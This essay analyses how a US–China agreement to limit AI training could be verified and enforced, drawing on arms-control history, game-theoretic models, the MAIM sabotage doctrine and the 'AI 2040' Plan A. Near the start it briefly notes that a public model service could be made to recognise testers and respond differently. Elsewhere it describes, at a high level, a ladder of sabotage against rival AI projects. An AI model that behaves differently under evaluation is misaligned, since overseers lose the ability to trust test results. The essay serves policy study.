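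Information also leaks without any formal programme. In a transcript that came out in 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke in unusual detail about the company's chips and training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checks several of his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. It also checks a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Such checks are necessary because executives may exaggerate to impress investors.

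### Released models, missing papers and official talks

Independent tests of a released model measure capability more directly than any other sign. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests but would struggle to fake skills on problems the model has never seen. Hiding a capability is much easier, because the developer can keep the model private or, as Baker and colleagues warn, program a public service to recognise testers and respond differently to them. Test results are therefore good evidence that a country has reached a given level of capability but poor evidence that it has not.

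Baker and colleagues note that the economic, scientific or military effects of a secret model might become visible only after it had caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. Those effects could take even longer to appear if the owner used the model only for AI research.

A sudden stop in publishing can also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This sign would be weaker in AI, because companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. A government could also hide a secret project by having its researchers keep publishing minor results.

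Researchers' job moves are similarly ambiguous, because people change jobs for many reasons. They could be more informative in a small field such as hardware security. Defeating the security features in chips would probably take specialists in that field, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. If several leading specialists stopped publishing and attending conferences at the same time, their colleagues would probably notice.

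Official talks reveal more about intentions and beliefs than about capability. Bessent's remark that China was probably many years behind in chips gave Beijing an idea of how Washington judged China's position, whether or not the judgment was right. A government's refusal to accept an inexpensive check might suggest that it has something to hide, but it might also reflect distrust of the inspectors. In nuclear non-proliferation, states have agreed to cooperate with inspectors, so inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses, but the US–China dialogue has created no such duty.

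### Full research transparency

A more ambitious option is to require all developers to publish their methods, as in the *AI 2040* scenario. If most new methods were already public, compliant developers would produce fewer surprises, so a surprising release would be much stronger evidence of cheating.

The drawback is that a covert project can use the published methods too. Suppose a covert project needs 24 months when others keep their methods secret, and monitoring produces an average of 0.05 findings a month. The chance that the project finishes undetected is

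e^(−0.05 × 24) = 30 per cent.

If published research cuts the time a covert project needs to 12 months, its chance of finishing undetected rises to 55 per cent. Monitoring would have to produce findings twice as often to bring that chance back to 30 per cent. Transparency therefore helps only if it improves detection by more than it speeds up the covert project. Publication also helps countries and groups outside the agreement, and there may be no inspectors watching them.

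Developers could instead disclose their methods only to inspectors. That would still help with attribution and give less away, but a government with access to the inspectors' files could pass the methods to its own secret project. Neither arrangement would reveal a method that only the secret project had found.

### Combining weak signs

Several weak signs can together provide a useful chance of detection. The second column gives hypothetical chances that each of five signs would expose a covert project within one round.

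| Sign | Average chance | Careful project | Careless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Missing chips | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Whistleblowers | 15% | 3.8% | 26.3% |
| Intelligence | 25% | 6.3% | 43.8% |
| Missing papers and researchers | 5% | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| At least one of the five | 56.4% | 17% | 80% |

If the signs are independent, the chance that all five fail is

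0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 43.6 per cent,

so at least one succeeds 56.4 per cent of the time. That is just enough to deter cheating in the earlier example of covert projects with δ = 0.9. None of the five signs would be enough alone.

The signs are probably not independent, however, because a state that hides one kind of evidence well is likely to hide the others well too. The last two columns assume that half of all covert projects are careful and half careless. The average chance of detection from each sign is unchanged, but for a careful project all five chances are a quarter of the average. The overall chance of detection falls to about 49 per cent, which is no longer enough to deter.

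Even that average is too optimistic, because a government knows more about its own secrecy than its rival does. A government that can run a careful project faces only a 17 per cent chance of detection, so it has more reason to cheat than a careless one, which faces an 80 per cent chance. Most covert projects would therefore be the ones that are hardest to find.

Signs can also share a source of error. The Horinger estimate relies on Epoch AI's own figures for Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips are in the buildings. If those figures are wrong, the estimate may be too, so it is not an independent check on them. An employee's report would be more independent of both.

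Adding signs also increases false alarms. If each of the five gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of rounds, there would be at least one false alarm in about 5 per cent of rounds. In the earlier calculation, that rate nearly doubled the chance of detection needed. Requiring two signs before raising an alarm would cut false alarms to about 0.1 per cent of rounds, but the chance of detecting a real project would fall from 56 to 16 per cent, even if the signs were independent. Using a vague sign to decide where to look more closely would avoid some of this loss.

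### How the signs compare

A large new data centre is hard to hide from rivals, but they would struggle to detect forbidden work inside it without the owner's consent. The ratings below are judgments based on current tools.

| Sign | How closely it tracks capability | How early it appears | How hard it is to fake or hide | Visible without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and stocks | Loosely | Before training | Hard for large quantities | Partly |
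| Construction | Loosely | A year or more before a new site opens | Hard for large sites, easier for small ones | Yes |
| Cooling and power | Limits how much computing is possible | Late in construction | Hard for large sites | Capacity mostly, actual use barely |
| Declared sites and chip counts | Loosely | Before training | Requires diverted chips and false records | No |
| Audited training records | Fairly closely, for declared runs | During or after training | Uncertain, because the tests are unfinished | No |
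| Hardware attestation | Fairly closely, for chips that have it | During training | Probably easy for a state today | No |
| Released models and independent tests | Very closely | After training, often months later | Hard to exaggerate, easy to hide | Yes, once released |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Varies with what the person knows | At any stage | Harder the more people are involved | Leaks yes, formal programmes no |
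| Missing papers and researchers | Weakly | Possibly before training | Easy | Yes |
| Published research methods | Fairly closely, for open projects | Often before the models that use them | Easy to withhold a secret method | Yes, if the rival publishes |
| Official talks | Weakly | At any stage | Easy | Only if the rival takes part |

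## What past arms control shows about detection and intrusive inspection

Governments have hidden forbidden or undeclared weapons work, often for longer than an AI agreement could tolerate. Five well-known cases took between a year and a half and 14 years to come to light.

| Secret activity | Began | Came to light | Delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975, when the ban took effect | October 1989 | 14½ years | A defector |
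| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | Around 1980 | Mid-1983 | About 3 years | An American satellite |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Around 1982 | Mid-1991 | About 9 years | Defeat in war, inspectors and a defector |
| Iran's enrichment site at Natanz | Around 2000 | August 2002 | About 2 years | An exiled opposition group |
| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | April 2009, by its own account | November 2010 | 19 months | North Korea showed it to visitors |

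All five cases took longer than 18 months to discover, which was the limit in the earlier example with three-month rounds and a δ of 0.9. A delay does the most harm when the hidden work yields its benefits before anyone discovers it, and the five cases differ a great deal in this respect.

### How the five programmes came to light

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while negotiating a ban. Its leaders approved the expansion at the end of 1971, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The final treaty left out a British proposal for on-site verification. Nearly 50 institutes and factories then worked on the weapons under civilian cover, many of them as part of a supposedly commercial drug company called Biopreparat. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by 1987 these sites could have produced 200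 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week.

An early clue came in 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts doubted the story, but the treaty had no monitoring body to investigate it, as The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* notes. Proof came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, according to The Guardian (2001). Russia admitted the programme in April 1992, and a second senior scientist defected later that year. CISSM says it is still unknown whether or when the work fully stopped.

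The case suggests that insiders in a closed state rarely talk. Biopreparat employed about 9,000 scientists and engineers. If that number was constant, they worked about 130,000 person-years between March 1975 and Pasechnik's defection. At the same rate, the chance that any of the 287 researchers in the earlier whistleblower example would defect and reveal the work in a given year is about 0.2 per cent, not the 76 per cent calculated there. One case cannot establish a rate, and Soviet scientists could seldom travel, but the earlier figure looks far too high for a determined state.

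The Krasnoyarsk radar was much easier to find. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they would be of little use for defending the interior against missiles. The Soviet Union built one deep inside Siberia, and an American satellite photographed it in 1983, about three years after construction began and before it could operate. The United States soon accused the Soviet Union of a violation, but Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. They did not admit the breach and agree to dismantle the radar until 1989, six years after it was found.

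Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors regularly inspected its declared nuclear sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings near the ones inspectors visited. The extent of the work became clear only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept inspectors with much wider powers. Even then, Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

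Iran's case shows why the wording of a reporting duty matters. At the time, its inspection agreement did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a breach. The exposure of Natanz nevertheless led inspectors to other work that Iran should have reported, some of it dating back to the 1980s. Years of negotiations and sanctions followed, leading to the 2015 nuclear deal.

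A government can suspect that another country has a secret programme without knowing where it is or how far it has advanced. The United States had suspected North Korea of secret enrichment since at least 2002, and a 1994 agreement collapsed over the accusation. Yet the size of the Yongbyon plant still surprised American experts when North Korea showed them a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Natanz enrichment plant were discovered before they were operating. By the time their programs were discovered, Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon and the Soviet Union could already make biological weapons on a large scale. An AI agreement would need detection as early as at Krasnoyarsk and Natanz, but in less time, because training a model takes months while building a radar takes years.

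### Large objects and ordinary industry

Detection was quickest where the forbidden weapon was large and looked like nothing civilian. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that these ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Talks on limiting air forces failed, partly because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

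Biological weapons work is among the hardest to detect, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Building a data centre is about as visible as building a battleship, but a forbidden training run inside it can be hard to distinguish from permitted work, as with the tank.

The five delays are also a biased sample, because a programme that nobody ever found cannot appear in the table. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, and this was confirmed only in 1993, when the country's president announced that it had dismantled them. If he had said nothing, historians might still be unsure. Violations that rivals noticed and settled quickly are less famous, which biases the sample in the other direction. The table therefore shows that long concealment is possible, but not what share of secret programmes are found.

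### When proof of compliance exposes weaknesses

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely open their territory to inspectors because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections that prove a country is complying can also reveal where it is weak, and the other side may use that information in a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state may arm secretly and the other may monitor it. An agreement has to satisfy both. The chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating, which requires

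δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − I.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total gain from a deal, G is the value of the new weapons compared with being punished, and I is the cost of trying to get them.

If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 6, G is 20 and I is 0.2, the condition requires τ to be at least 22 per cent. Doubling the secret effort's chance of success in each period raises that minimum to 54 per cent.

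The other condition sets a maximum level of access, beyond which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. If access at that level gives a 40 per cent chance of detection, agreement is possible in the slower case, between 22 and 40 per cent, but not in the faster one.

Without this danger, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, a state that is cheated is no worse off militarily than it would have been without a deal, and both sides save the cost of arming until one of them cheats. This result is more optimistic than Gan's model of a pause, in which the time left to respond shrinks as chips accumulate. Coe and Vaynman also assume that successful arming becomes known at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its weapons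 as leverage in bargaining, but a government with a powerful AI model might prefer to keep it secret.

Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. To prove that it had given up its weapons, Iraq would have had to open Saddam's palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him and concealed the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection teams to contact plotters. Iraq obstructed inspections of these places. Although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

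Iraq's earlier success at hiding its work made this false alarm more likely. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing programmes in 2002, but they expected to find little even if the programmes existed. Suppose analysts initially see a 50 per cent chance that a country is cheating. If their search had a 90 per cent chance of finding a real programme, finding nothing lowers their estimate to 9 per cent. If it had only a 20 per cent chance, finding nothing lowers their estimate to 44 per cent. Without inspections, a country with a reputation for concealment therefore struggles to prove that it has complied.

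Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War. These settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure the share of failed agreements the theory explains. In each case they had to judge from documents how severe the trade-off was, and there were other obstacles to agreement, such as the hostility between Washington and Baghdad.

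### Where AI data centres fit

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by integration, which is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets in the process if integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases covering 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

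| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Best prospects for agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, which may need intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements. |

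Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". Its one agreement, the ban on biological weapons, had no effective verification. They expect AI to fall into this group too, because a military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and both armed forces and businesses will use AI for many purposes. They suggest that governments limit what others do with AI instead of who may have it. Under such limits, however, a rival would detect a violation only after the harm was done.

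AI was not one of their 29 cases. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, so their forecast about AI extends the theory beyond the data. The forecast is also about military uses of AI, while the restraints discussed here mostly limit the size of training runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers.

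Where a data centre falls on the two scales depends on the rule. A limit on building new sites would be fairly easy to check from outside, so it would resemble the naval treaties. A cap on training would be close to the dead zone, because a software change can switch the same chips from permitted to forbidden work, and checking them might expose military and commercial secrets.

Governments could improve these ratings by changing how they use the technology. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the two superpowers agreed to limit them without inspections. If developers trained frontier models only at dedicated sites, with no intelligence or military work nearby, inspectors would learn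 fewer unrelated secrets. They would learn more if developers split training runs across many ordinary data centres.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

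Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not scientific findings. Experts could not have settled the matter alone, because in the repeated game the number of visits needed depends on the rival's patience, which seismology cannot measure. Suppose there are 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would find the test 6 per cent of the time and seven visits 14 per cent. With the standard payoffs and one-year rounds, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is about 5 per cent if δ is 0.95, 11 per cent if it is 0.9 and 25 per cent if it is 0.8. Three visits would therefore deter the most patient of these rivals, seven would also deter the next, and neither number would deter the least patient.

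Opponents of an agreement can also use real technical doubts to raise the standard for verification. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a very large cavity. Critics of the test ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide other signs of the test. Daley expects similar disputes over the smallest secret training run that verification of an AI agreement must be able to detect. Some objections will identify real defects, and others will come from people who want no agreement.

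### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a data centre's records can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where it is short of chips and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected country must also consider what future AI systems might learn from records it hands over today. It therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics in the other country then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

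A simple example shows how the room for agreement can disappear. Suppose a country gives a rival some share of its data centre records. With all the records, the rival would have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a breach, and with half of them a 30 per cent chance. The rival insists on at least a 30 per cent chance, so it needs at least half the records. Handing over all the records would do the country 30 units of damage, and smaller shares would do proportionally less. The country will accept at most 20 units, so it can hand over up to two-thirds. Any share between a half and two-thirds would satisfy both.

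Now suppose better software raises detection with complete records to 75 per cent and the damage to 60 units. The rival needs only 40 per cent of the records, but the country will hand over no more than a third, so they cannot reach a deal. They still could if the damage rose only to 45 units. The result depends on whether the new software is better at finding breaches or at finding everything else, and nobody has measured this for AI.

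Daley's argument applies mainly to checks that need the other side's help. Better observation from outside can make a deal easier because neither side has to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the missile limits of the 1970s possible, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the missiles' new appearance. Both changes let the superpowers avoid the dispute over access that had ended the talks of the 1960s.

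One reply to Daley is that a narrow check can prove compliance without revealing the secrets around it. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. Negotiators needed a way to verify that a factory was not producing banned missiles without revealing technical details of the permitted ones it made. They agreed on a sensor that would show only whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type. The AI equivalent would be a device that reports only whether a training run stayed below the cap.

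Daley supports this approach and says the inspected country should be able to check what a device collected, kept and passed on, a requirement he calls "filterability". He cites research that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but notes that it did not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. A filter also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Unlike a missile leaving a factory through a gate, a training run can be split up or disguised, so a yes-or-no answer about one run does not show whether there were others.

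A neutral inspectorate could also keep any secrets it learned confidential and report only on compliance. Both governments would have to trust it, and the reported CIA infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives them reason for caution.

### When knowing a rival's capability adds to the danger

Inspections might also show each country how advanced the other is, which could either calm a race or intensify it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states developing a dangerous technology. Each state has a given research capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which lowers its performance in the race by the same amount. The winner's safety level is the probability that its use of the technology avoids a disaster that would harm both states.

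The chance of winning depends on the lead in performance, d, and on how decisive the race is, m:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−md)).

With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent if m is 10. When m is low, luck matters more, so a state gains little by cutting safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which each state knows only its own. With openness, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the leader feels secure and the laggard has little hope of winning, but rivals who learn that they are close cut safety to get ahead. In their main example, openness is safer when m is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that.

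In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The term η measures how much a state loses if its rival wins, on a scale from 0 to 1. If η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with a gap of 0.45 and 90 per cent with a gap of 0.09.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik publicly demonstrated a close rival's capability and led the United States to speed up its own space programme. These examples fit the model only loosely,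 because the missile build-up was a race in numbers as well as technology, and neither case can be used to measure the risk of the kind of disaster in the model.

It is unclear what the model implies for the United States and China, because estimates of the gap between them range from almost nothing to many months, and nobody knows how decisive a lead would be. The model also doesn't include an agreement that the states could enforce by watching each other. Under such an agreement, evidence that a rival is keeping to a cap can support reciprocity, even if evidence of its exact capability would make the race worse. This is another reason for inspectors to report little beyond whether a country has complied.

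In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026), a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability can warn the public, but a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory that issued the warning is more than 40 per cent likely to be advanced. With one set of payoffs, advanced laboratories publish 10 per cent of their findings, the others publish 22.5 per cent, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Increasing the benefit of reporting by 50 per cent would produce 50 per cent more warnings, but the rival would then speed up after three-quarters of them.

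Ding finds that a separate confidential channel can make each public warning less likely to speed up the rival. The US–China incident channel would lack that advantage, because its messages go directly to the rival. A government might therefore stay silent about an accident to avoid revealing how advanced its models are, as well as embarrassment.

### Chinese and American attitudes to inspection

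Chinese experts favour talks on shared risks but are cautious about transparency. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term. Sun adds that verification problems and distrust make dialogue harder, and recommends building on agreed principles before substantive military talks. Xiao Qian proposes joint discussions on testing AI models, better communication about major incidents, and confidence-building measures. These steps would require much less access than checking a cap on training.

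The contributors are scholars and do not speak for the Chinese government. China has accepted some inspections. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has admitted international inspectors since then. But when negotiating the 1996 nuclear test ban, it pushed for a rule that would make on-site inspections harder to approve.

The United States has often demanded inspections and then worried about being inspected itself. A 1951 CIA report that Coe and Vaynman quote warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere". They later concluded that the United States could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods.

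Biotechnology is probably the closest precedent for AI laboratories, because private companies hold many of the secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological weapons ban, arguing that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without reliably detecting violations. AI companies limit what even friendly outsiders may publish or examine, as METR's visit to Anthropic and the investigation of OpenAI's agents showed. The companies would have stronger reasons to resist inspectors from China.

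The leading country also has more to lose if inspectors learn its methods. In Gan's main example, about four-fifths of the follower's early progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, so a Chinese inspector who learned a new training method could shorten the time the United States has to respond. An American inspector in China might learn less about new methods but more about chip shortages, and Washington could use that information to tighten export controls. Equal access would therefore expose each country to a different risk, and an agreement might have to let each side protect different things.

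## How to respond when the evidence is late or ambiguous

Discovering a breach deters the next one only if the injured government responds. It could ask for an explanation, send inspectors, restrict exports, resume its own AI development or sabotage the other country's. The ratings below are judgments.

| Response | Speed | Proportion | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Hours or days | Suits even a slight suspicion | Almost complete, though it may reveal what the asker can see |
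| Challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site | Days or weeks, if an agreement already allows it | Suits a suspicion about a particular site | Good, except for any secrets the inspectors learn |
| Export restrictions | Months or years before shortages slow development | Adjustable by product and quantity | Partial, because the buyer may switch suppliers for good |
| Resumed development | Immediate with chips already running, months with new capacity | Adjustable by the size of training runs | Poor, because new models and methods remain |
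| Sabotage | Days or months, depending on preparation | Hard to control | Poor, especially after physical damage |

The responses that are easiest to undo would not stop a breakout. Resumed development and sabotage might stop one, but they are hard to undo. Export restrictions fall in between, but they are currently a weak threat against China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If Bessent is right that China orders few of the American chips it can legally buy, ending those sales would do it little harm.

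### How sure a government needs to be

Suppose a response does B units of good if the other country has cheated and W units of harm if it has not. A government that puts the probability of cheating at p should respond if pB is greater than (1 − p)W, which means

p > W/(W + B).

The values in this table are invented, but they show how the standard of proof changes.

| Response | Harm if wrong (W) | Good if right (B) | Probability of cheating needed |
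|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Resume limited training | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Attack a data centre | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Attack a data centre when the rival seems close to a decisive lead | 90 | 360 | 20% |

In the earlier example, a surprisingly good Chinese model raised the probability of cheating to about 12 per cent, which would be enough to justify asking a question but none of the other responses. The last row is the most worrying, because fear of a decisive lead lowers the standard of proof for the most destructive response.

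A false alarm costs much less in a trade dispute. A country that wrongly imposes a tariff can lift it, and the main loss is some months of sales. World Trade Organization rules also limit retaliation to the amount of harm done. A mistaken attack on a data centre could destroy billions of dollars of equipment and provoke a counterattack. If each government had a 5 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other had cheated, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be

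1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

Trading partners could live with that. Two nuclear powers that answered suspected breaches with attacks probably could not.

### Why copying the other side's move is hard

Tit-for-tat assumes that both players have the same moves, but the United States and China have different ones, starting with how many chips each could switch off. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If that share also held for the 22 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of the year, the United States had about 16 million and China about 2 million. Switching off a million would remove half of China's computing power but only about 6 per cent of the United States'. If each country switched off a tenth instead, the United States would switch off eight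 times as many chips as China.

Equal training runs can also have unequal effects. If China exceeded a cap to reach a level that American companies had already passed, an American run of the same size could push the frontier further and create new dangers for both countries. The US government might struggle to order such a run, since private companies own the chips. Leading Chinese companies have closer ties to their government and must assist it on request.

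The two countries also have different economic weapons. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that a narrow focus on chips, models and cloud services overstates American strength, and it counts raw materials among AI's critical inputs. China could answer a restriction on chips with one on rare earths, but the two governments might disagree about how large a rare-earth restriction would match a given chip restriction.

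Such disagreements can make a dispute grow. Suppose each side thinks the other's last move did 20 per cent more harm than the other side intended, and responds by intending as much harm as it perceives. After five responses, the intended harm is about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) the original. If each side instead responds with four-fifths of the harm it perceives, every response is 4 per cent smaller than the one before. This is another reason for the generosity that helps tit-for-tat survive errors. The two governments could also avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand which responses count as equivalent.

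### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases deterrence mainly on the threat of sabotage. It argues that no great power would wait while a rival built an AI that could dominate it or escape control, so a country bidding for dominance should expect others to disable its project before it is finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

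In their view, MAIM already exists without a treaty, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage and hard to protect. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The underground centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

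1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which they consider probably unnecessary.
5. Threats against assets unrelated to AI.

One clear advantage of MAIM over tit-for-tat is that sabotage is meant to stop a project before it produces a lead that could end the game.

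But sabotage can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps conceal cyberattacks. A sabotaged developer that blames a software fault will not know that a rival has punished it, so the sabotage delays the project without deterring another attempt. A developer with a real fault may suspect sabotage and retaliate.

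Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that MAIM needs maintenance. They want each side to make clear how its responses would escalate, build its data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify those data centres. Each side could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would let it spare data centres that only serve customers. AI inspectors might eventually check a site and report only whether it complied, and the countries could install joint off-switches. These measures require a good deal of cooperation, so MAIM is less of an alternative to an agreement than it first appears.

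### Whether sabotage avoids the observation problem

A government cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) identifies four difficulties:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are incomplete signs of progress, as DeepSeek-R1 showed.
- A breakthrough could come too fast for intelligence agencies to understand it in time.
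- Development is spread over many companies and sites.
- Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, so it may itself raise tension.

Speed is a problem because, at the rate used earlier for a covert project (0.05 findings a month), the chance of at least one finding within two weeks is only about 2 per cent.

A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In one of AI Frontiers' examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a sprint towards superintelligence. In another, they miss a new model design and China gains a decisive lead. Each government also knows that seeming close to success may lead the other to attack, which gives both a reason to attack first.

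The threat is not equally strong on both sides. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the security analyst Greg Allen said that Chinese attackers greatly outmatch American AI firms. Washington might therefore learn less about a Chinese project than Beijing would about an American one, and have fewer ways to disrupt it quietly.

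AI Frontiers still regards MAIM as a useful starting point and proposes two repairs. Governments should watch more signs, including new algorithms, model designs, more efficient use of data, talent and energy, and set clear thresholds for action. Watching more signs would help only modestly, because new methods leave little physical trace and each added sign brings more false alarms. Clear thresholds would make it less likely that one side misreads the other, though a rival would also learn how far it can go without punishment. They would work best for something both sides can measure, such as an undeclared data centre above a certain size.

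### Plan A and the threat to destroy computing power

The AI Futures Project calls the deal in *AI 2040* "Plan A". The project's announcement presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries would declare their computing power and pause new training. Each would later resume training in data centres that the other audits, under a capability limit that both raise at the same time. Developers would publish their methods but not the weights of their best models.

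Plan A's response to a collapse of the deal is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within the rival's military reach. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to prevent their capture. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. These measures are meant to make progress reversible, so that a country that cheats loses the computing power it hoped to exploit.

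The largest gap in the range of responses is between disagreement and destruction. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses a scenario episode in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critique argues that an agreement should set procedures for such disputes in advance, as the World Trade Organization does for trade. One of the scenario's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that openness plus the threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation.

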